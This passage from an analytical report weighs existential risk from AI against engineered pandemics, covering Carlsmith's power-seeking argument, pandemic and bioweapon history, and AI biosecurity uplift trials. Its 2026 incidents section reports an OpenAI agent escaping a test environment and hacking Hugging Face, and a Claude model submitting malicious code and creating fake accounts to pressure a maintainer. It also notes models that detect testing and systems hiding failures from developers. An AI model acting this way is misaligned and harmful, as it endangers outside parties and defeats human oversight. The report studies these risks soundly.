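5. People fail to correct the problem. A laboratory could easily shut down a system that it caught trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. Competition might also tempt companies to keep using systems they distrusted. But defenders would have AI tools of their own, and misaligned systems might compete with one another as well as with people.

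*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well while developers were testing it and badly at other times.

### From premises to a probability

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises. He estimated how likely each was to be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The running total in the table is the product of the probabilities so far.

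| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
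| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. AI progress since 2021 makes the 65% for the first premise look low, and changing it to 95% raises the original total to about 7.5%. The 40% for the step from $1 trillion of damage to the loss of all human power is more doubtful. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. There is little evidence for 40% over, say, 10%, and using 10% with the other original figures unchanged lowers the total to about 1.3%.

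This kind of calculation is sensitive to its inputs, as a hypothetical example shows. If an argument has five premises, each with a probability of 60%, the probability that all five are true is 0.6^5, or about 8%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore differ fourfold about the conclusion.

Premises are also often correlated, which means that learning that one is true should change the probability of the others. The correct formula for three premises is

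P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, three premises, A, B and C, each have a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise therefore has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three figures gives 12.5%. But if A is true, control is probably hard, so the probability of B rises to 82%. If A and B are both true, the probability of C rises to about 89%. The correct probability that all three are true is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times as high.

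Carlsmith used conditional probabilities to avoid this error, but he warned that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. The number of premises can also distort the result. Someone reluctant to give any step more than 90% will reach at most 59% if the argument is split into five steps, and 35% if it is split into ten. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. A catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

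His tests gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. The calculation is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for setting a funder's budget.

### AI as a normal technology

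In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but still count as normal by their definition. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adjust.

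Each stage takes time. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that slow adoption therefore leaves time to respond.

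Separately, they argue that people can control AI systems without first making the systems' goals match their own, and that such control does not seem particularly hard. They recommend placing many of the limits outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also recommend resilience, the capacity to adapt to unpredicted harms.

The best-known opponents of the "AI as Normal Technology" view wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building better AI systems. It predicts that the resulting models will be so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Both sides expect continuous progress, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between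 AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together, but the *AI 2027* group thinks progress will accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They also expected outside bottlenecks to prevent it from producing superintelligence, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling a machine-learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, to take the possibility seriously. He said his framework would hold unless something such as recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's AI systems have taken on more of its development work, and warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. The disagreement has shifted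 from whether AI can speed up its own development towards how much that would change outside the laboratory.

Slow adoption of AI protects most against a gradual loss of human influence, because that harm requires institutions everywhere to rely on AI. It protects much less against an attacker, who needs only one capable model and does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to reorganise. It would also do little about a misaligned system inside an AI company, where staff can start using a model as soon as it is ready.

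### Doubts about goals and confidence in early warnings

Some sceptics doubt that AI systems will have goals that lead them to seek power. People often act from habit or settle for the first option that is good enough, and AI systems might do the same, which would give them little reason to keep acquiring resources. Arguments about power-seeking are often based on an agent that maximises a single reward, which may be a poor description of the systems people build. A very intelligent system might also revise its goals over time, so a bad outcome that left people alive might not be permanent.

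Carlsmith replies that his argument requires only that systems behave enough like planners for people to predict their behaviour by treating them as planners. He does not assume a maximiser or a fixed set of goals. This answers the objection that AI must have a particular internal design to be dangerous, but it does not show how often trained systems would seek power. Carlsmith also says that confusion about concepts such as planning is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

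Other sceptics expect problems to appear while they are still small. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice AI systems' goals going wrong well before the results are catastrophic. They would then have time to find solutions and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems are easier to correct and will probably give "warning shots", and incidents with AI agents have since provided some.

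Carlsmith doubts that warnings are enough. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. More capable systems can better predict what people will detect, so visible failures may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Some companies or governments may carry on because they see less risk or have more to gain, and their rivals will then feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote.

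Early warnings are more reassuring if AI capabilities grow slowly after the first clear one, and if researchers can tell a real fix from a superficial one.

### How the AI hazard differs from a biological one

Carlsmith worries about AI in particular because a misaligned system could work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist them. He accepts that pathogens are a closer comparison because they multiply. They also evolve, so variants that escape immunity can spread, but evolution cannot plan for future defences. An attacker could choose a pathogen with known defences in mind but would have little control over it after releasing it. A capable misaligned system could keep changing its behaviour as people changed their defences, and could hide what it was doing.

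Doctors can learn how a disease spreads and whom it kills from an outbreak of a hundred cases, and studying the disease does not make its symptoms harder to detect. However, a deliberate release of a new pathogen might come without any smaller outbreak first. AI developers have many chances to see small failures, but a long period without seeing one could mean either that they have solved the problem or that their systems have become better at avoiding detection.

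Defences against disease are also easier to prepare in advance than defences against AI. Governments can store protective equipment and improve indoor air without knowing which airborne disease will come next. Some protections against AI also last, such as secure software, offline backups and a reliable way to cut power to a data centre. But methods for monitoring and controlling AI must keep up with each new generation of models. Biosecurity funders can therefore buy some protection that is ready to use, while AI safety funders depend more on research into methods that may not work on later systems.

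AI can also increase or reduce other risks. The same scientific ability could help an attacker make a pathogen or help a company design a vaccine. Rosenfeld thinks AI could compress decades of scientific progress into months or years. That could bring cures much sooner, and he acknowledges that each year of delay might lead to more deaths, but it could also bring dangerous technologies before people had defences against them. A pandemic could also increase the risk from AI. Carlsmith expects that people would feel strong pressure to use a powerful system that could quickly design a vaccine, even if they suspected it was unsafe.

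For these reasons, some funders treat AI both as a risk and as something that changes every other risk. Rosenfeld's team counts engineered pandemics among the AI dangers it tries to reduce, although Coefficient Giving also has a separate biosecurity fund. To use invented figures again, the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century might be 1% without AI and 2% with it. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, the second figure would instead be below 1%.

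If the risk is 2%, safeguards that removed AI's contribution would reduce it by one percentage point. Pandemic defences that halved whatever risk there was would also reduce it by one point, twice as much as they would in a world without AI. Together, the two measures would reduce the risk to 0.5%, a reduction of 1.5 points rather than 2. A funder who added up the separate benefits of its AI and biosecurity grants would overestimate their combined effect.

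## What past events show

The disasters in the last two sections are hypothetical, but smaller ones have happened. Biology has a long record of pandemics, weapons programmes and laboratory accidents. The AI record is much shorter, and its most relevant incidents date from 2026.

### Natural pandemics

The Black Death, an outbreak of plague that began in 1346, probably killed a larger share of humanity than any other event in recorded history. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, estimates the share at about 10%. If a third of Europeans died, their deaths made up 5.5% of the world's population. Fabiano adds 1.5% for the Middle East and North Africa. Almost no records exist from Asia, so he adds 3% by assuming that China's death rate was half of Europe's.

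Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) relies on newer research into parish and tax records, which puts the death toll in Europe at 50% to 60% of the population. Combining that rate with Fabiano's figures for the other regions raises the world death toll to 13% or 14% of the population.

| Event | Years | Estimated share of the world's population killed |
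|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | about 10% (range 5% to 15%) |
| Epidemics, war and slavery in the Americas | 1492–1600 | about 10% |
| First plague pandemic | 541–750 | 0.6% to 4.4% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 0.9% to 5.3% |
| COVID-19 | 2020–2023 | about 0.3% |

In the Americas, the native population fell from about 54 million before 1492 to 5.6 million in 1600. The table divides that loss by a world population of 461 million, the figure given in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020). Several diseases struck people who had no immunity, while invaders were also killing and enslaving them. Some peoples lost an even larger share of their population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a loss of 98% among the Western Abenaki of North America. Although disease was not the only cause, these cases are a reason not to assume that it can kill at most half of a population.

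Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17.5 million to 100 million. Fabiano prefers the lower figure because a 2018 study found that any total above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, but Our World in Data uses 50 million to 100 million. The choice affects forecasts because the tournament's teams counted past epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity, and the 1918 influenza qualifies only on the higher estimates.

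Even for COVID-19, researchers have to estimate most of the deaths. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, at 22.1 million from 2020 to 2023. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. The Economist, whose estimate Our World in Data uses, puts excess deaths at 27 million by November 2023.

The Black Death may not meet the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, because it lasted about seven years. No other natural pandemic on record comes close to that threshold.

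### Weapons programmes and attacks

Eleven states ran offensive biological weapons programmes at some time between 1915 and 1994, according to the histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. Most of these programmes were small and unsophisticated. President Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to establish a large new one. The Soviet programme continued after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992 (*A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*).

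Outsiders knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes historians who describe American intelligence on the subject as thin before 1972 and often of dubious value for the rest of the decade. The historians learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified records. The lack of any known programme on that scale today is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

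States have seldom used biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases of use or possible use in 85 years, or about one every five years. They halved that rate in their estimate because most cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention, many of them during wars between great powers. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Meeting the tournament's threshold today would take 800 million deaths, about 27,000 times as many as in that outbreak.

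Biological attacks by groups and individuals have killed very few people. A US review listed 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015, which killed one person in total, and 42 incidents of biological terrorism from 1972 to 2014. Only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone. In 2001, anthrax sent through the US mail infected 22 people and killed five of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 17 infections, probably because they counted the dead separately. *Emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases* also lists a cult's contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts in the 1990s.

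The anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a research laboratory. Manheim and Lewis (2022) conclude in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that access to samples there and experience gained in research made the attack possible. This is only one case, but it suggests that years of scientific training will not screen out everyone who might misuse a pathogen.

### Laboratory accidents

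Manheim and Lewis list 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to dangerous pathogens. Most infected nobody or only a few people, but there are exceptions:

- An H1N1 influenza virus infected millions of people around the world in 1977 and 1978. Manheim and Lewis class its release as an accident but do not know what kind of programme it came from.
- Smallpox escaped at the University of Birmingham's medical school in Britain in 1978 and killed one person.
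- An anthrax leak from the Soviet weapons programme killed at least 100 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979.
- The SARS virus infected two researchers at a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and spread to between 6 and 11 other people. One researcher's mother died.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, of which 69% involved staff errors in following procedures. American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none led to a death or to a second case (*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*).

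In 2004 and 2005, about 6,500 laboratories received samples of H2N2 influenza as part of a routine test of their diagnostic work. This type of influenza caused the 1957 pandemic, which killed about 2 million people. No one caught the virus from the samples, partly because of luck.

Every list of this kind is incomplete because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments that break the weapons convention have reason to hide their accidents. Manheim and Lewis checked an earlier review of the medical literature and found only three of their 71 events in it. They think their own total is considerably too low, especially for events outside the United States. Researchers also disagree on whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, accidents have killed more than 20 million people. Otherwise, the confirmed death toll is very small.

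### Extrapolating to larger events

In all these records, a few events account for most of the harm. Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least 1,000 people each. The median toll was 76,000 but the average was 4.9 million, because the Black Death and a few others were so large. Researchers often describe such data with a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (u/x)^α

X is the number of deaths in an event, u is the smallest death toll the formula covers, and α sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 0.5, an event ten times as large is about three times as rare.

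Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an α of 0.5 from earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. With u set at one death, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million. They offered this as a rough first guess and later used it to estimate the value of biosecurity spending.

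The result depends heavily on α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the attack on 5 billion people nine times less likely, and raising it to 1 makes the attack 70,000 times less likely. The largest attack mentioned had somewhat more than 1,000 casualties, so nobody can check whether the same α holds for events a million times larger. Small attacks with chemicals or anthrax are also weak evidence about a contagious weapon, because neither spreads from person to person.

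Epidemics provide more data, but researchers still disagree about how rare the largest ones are. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the distribution of death tolls has an extremely "fat" tail, meaning that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its death toll rises. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits at least as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the probability of very large epidemics falls faster than under a power law. The table uses Corral's two fitted curves to calculate the chance that an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people reaches a given death toll.

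| Deaths | Power law | Log-normal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137.5 million (the Black Death in this dataset) | 3.4% | 1.3% | about 3 |
| 800 million | 1.9% | 0.3% | about 6 |
| 5 billion | 1.0% | 0.06% | about 17 |

The two curves diverge only where there are no data, so more analysis of the same 72 epidemics is unlikely to show which is right.

Both curves are probably too pessimistic. Since 2000, the dataset includes about one epidemic every two years. At that rate, the log-normal curve implies a chance of about 11% that an epidemic will kill 800 million people by 2100, and the power law implies about 50%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance for natural pathogens at 1%. Much of the gap may come from missing data. Most of the epidemics came from a Wikipedia list, and Corral found only one between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Chroniclers forgot the small epidemics, so the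 share that became enormous looks larger than it was. The dataset also puts the Black Death at 35% of the world's population, more than three times Fabiano's estimate. Most of these epidemics also happened before vaccines and antibiotics.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a better record, with 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later epidemics because modern medicine had cut many of them short. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They also found a power-law tail, with an α of 0.71, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. In 1918, the expected interval between epidemics as intense as that year's influenza was 91 years. At the rate of epidemics from 2000 to 2019, it is about 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often,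 which they consider plausible because of environmental change, it would fall to 127 years.

In a conference abstract with the same title, Marani and colleagues went much further, estimating that a pandemic would kill most of humanity at least once every 12,000 years on average. At that rate, there would have been about 25 such pandemics in the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed. Genetic studies point to one or two severe falls in population, and Fabiano reports that the leading explanations are a volcanic eruption and war. The modern rate could be higher because early humans lived in small, scattered groups, but the estimate still seems too high.

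None of these curves covers engineered pathogens, because they were fitted to data on pathogens that evolved naturally. The record of biological weapons does not provide the missing data, since no known pandemic began with a pathogen that people had altered, and there are no past events involving mirror bacteria.

### The AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion (The Record's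 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

The agent had escaped from confinement during a security test and reached the internet (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agent had also entered the systems of another company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI tightened the security of its tests, which slowed its research somewhat. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cites the incident (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because both had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

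In the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the test does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

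People also used AI agents to carry out cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not of a new kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the figure does not count them separately. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

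### How far the two records can be compared

The July incidents resemble laboratory accidents more than attacks. In each case, researchers were studying a dangerous ability when something escaped, and nobody meant to harm the victim. As in biology, disclosure also depends on people with reasons to stay quiet. The public first learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from the victim, and a victim with weaker security might never have noticed it.

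The differences between the biological and AI records are larger than the similarities. The biological record includes tens of millions of deaths in the past century alone, and researchers can use it to estimate how often natural epidemics of a given size occur. None of the AI incidents described here is known to have killed anyone. There are too few of them to make a similar estimate, and there is no agreed way to measure their size, because harms such as stolen credentials can't be put on the same scale as deaths.

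A base rate is also useful only if the process behind it stays roughly the same. Plague in 1400 was much like plague in 1350, but AI models change within months, so a rate measured with one model may be wrong for the next. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real situations.

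In 2026, an OpenAI agent showed that an AI agent can leave its test environment and break into outside computers without anyone asking it to. Hugging Face caught and contained it, so this was far from loss of control. The autumn attacks are better evidence about misuse, because they show criminals adopting AI agents quickly once cheap ones are available, but they are weak evidence about catastrophe, since ordinary defences would have stopped most of them.

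### Whether a lack of catastrophes is reassuring

Scientists have been able to alter genes directly for about 50 years, and no engineered pandemic has occurred. That rules out only very high risks. If the chance had been 6% every year, the probability of 50 years without one would have been about 5%, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1% a year, the probability is 61%, so the record is quite compatible with that risk, which would add up to 63% over a century. AI agents that can work alone for hours have existed for only a year or two, so their record rules out almost no level of risk.

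The risk may also have been much lower in the past than it is now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their estimates leave out the possibility that technology could make advanced weapons much easier to build, which they consider the main source of future danger. They add that uncertainty about a very small risk usually raises the estimate. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. This reasoning is correct, but it can make almost any danger look serious, so anyone using it needs a specific reason to believe the higher figure.

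Berger acknowledged that extinction raises a further problem. Only survivors can look back, so humanity's long survival cannot by itself show that the risk was low. But this applies only to events that leave no observers. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would have left survivors to record it, so its absence from the last few centuries is evidence that such pandemics are rare. If large disasters follow a power law with an α of 0.5, there should be about ten events that kill at least 50 million people for every one that kills 5 billion. Humans can also observe the extinction of other species, and disease has very rarely wiped out a mammal species, so the evidence that natural pandemics seldom threaten a whole species does not rest on human survival alone.

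Evidence from past events helps in assessing the risks of engineered pathogens and AI only if smaller disasters usually come before the largest one. Neither field has a long enough record to show whether they do.

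## What trials and model tests show about AI

AI could make biotechnology more dangerous by letting more people do harmful biological work, or by letting skilled people do worse things than they could alone. This is where the risks from the two technologies overlap most directly. Researchers can test parts of this claim by measuring a model's uplift, which is the difference in results between people who use the model for a biological task and people who have only other resources, usually the internet.

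Novices far outnumber experts, but each novice has little chance of doing anything dangerous. If 1,000 novices each attempted an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 10 experts each did so with a 1 in 100 chance, each group would average 0.1 successful attacks. If AI doubled everyone's chances, both averages would rise to 0.2, but the experts' attacks might kill more people.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, distinguishes general chatbots from biological design tools, which are specialised models for work such as designing biological molecules. It describes chatbots as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to develop weapons, and warns that future design tools could help people create more harmful pathogens, or even new ones. Almost all the trials so far have studied chatbots.

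### Trials of written plans

The earliest controlled studies compared written plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND had 36 people with varied experience plan an attack, some using only the internet and others using the internet and one of two chatbots. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one chatbot scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

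In the same month, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but again neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now out of date because the models they tested are several generations old.

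Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the trials Anthropic ran that year, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on average as the control group, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model. With groups this small, a few unusually able people could change the average considerably. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers as of July 2025, although OpenAI had run its own study the year before.

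Later trials tested experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well with the model as with the internet alone. In 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial with 33 biologists, also with doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

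A developer that tests its own product chooses the task, the participants and what to publish. It also has a commercial reason to find little danger. Anthropic's findings of danger are therefore somewhat more credible, since they led to restrictions that cost it money and annoyed customers. The more serious limitation is that these trials end with a written plan, and a better plan helps an attacker only if someone can carry it out.

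### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Until 2026, published studies of hands-on work were rare and had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together represent a complex biological procedure. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, gave them safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in the tasks.

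The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen people access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three tasks at the core of the procedure. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant belonged to.

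| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Same outcome, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success at a typical task of this kind | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The top row is the registered result. It shows no benefit, but its interval is very wide. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, it had about a one in three chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. An 80% chance would have required more than 500 participants.

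To learn more from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, which produced the lower two rows. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps with a typical task. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. They also divided the work into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. The steps are not independent, however, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group with a few more persistent members would therefore lead on most of them.

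Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

There are two main explanations for the weak result. Participants may have lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words, in which case better chatbots might not help much. Or the models may have given bad advice, which better models could correct. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often been wrong, so lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

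The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial using current models. These models still may not make a large difference, because correct advice is of limited use to someone who cannot follow it.

### What written tests can show

Laboratory trials take months, and developers release models faster than that, so they rely heavily on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). AI has done very well on these. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A few months later, only 5.2% of participants with access to leading models in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks.

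Written tests also show a large benefit for novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, either with AI models or with the internet alone. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The average score rose from 5% to 28% on one virology test and from 10% to 41% on a test about human pathogens. Novices with AI often came close to the experts' scores or exceeded them.

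*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls this study and Active Site's the most rigorous attempts so far to bring evidence to the debate. The two studies appeared in the same month, but their results point to different conclusions. The simplest explanation is that they measured different things. A person answering a question needs only the answer, while a person working in a laboratory also has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the work correctly by hand.

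Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. If testers got a model's best performance and it still could not answer basic questions about a procedure, it is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but a beginner might also get little practical help from a model that answers them all. Recent scores also vary between tests. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 44% on a benchmark about laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for human experts. The UK AI Security Institute had already found models that surpassed people with doctorates at troubleshooting. OpenAI has since released more capable models.

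Stephen Turner reviews this research in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) and asks how far the results of such tests are from an estimate of real danger. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. He now leads a study of the same question, and the Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million for it in September 2026.

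UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a study that has no results yet. About 150 students of biology and related subjects will write or correct laboratory protocols using either a leading AI model or web search. Professional scientists will score each protocol and then try to carry it out with harmless organisms, without knowing which group produced it. This should show whether protocols that score well on paper also work in practice. Professionals will do the laboratory work, so the study will not show what the students could have achieved alone.

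### Specialised models and automated laboratories

There is much less evidence about biological design tools. CSIS points to the rapid progress of models such as Evo 2, which is trained on DNA sequences, but gains in general ability do not show how much a tool would help an attacker. That help is difficult to measure because testing whether an expert with a design tool can create a worse pathogen would mean making the pathogen, which researchers cannot safely do. Trials with novices can avoid this problem by using known procedures and harmless materials.

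One small study tested whether chatbots help people understand an unfamiliar biological threat. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists who knew nothing about mirror bacteria to predict what would happen if someone made them. The participants with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models gave them false information. The difference was not statistically significant, and newer models might do better.

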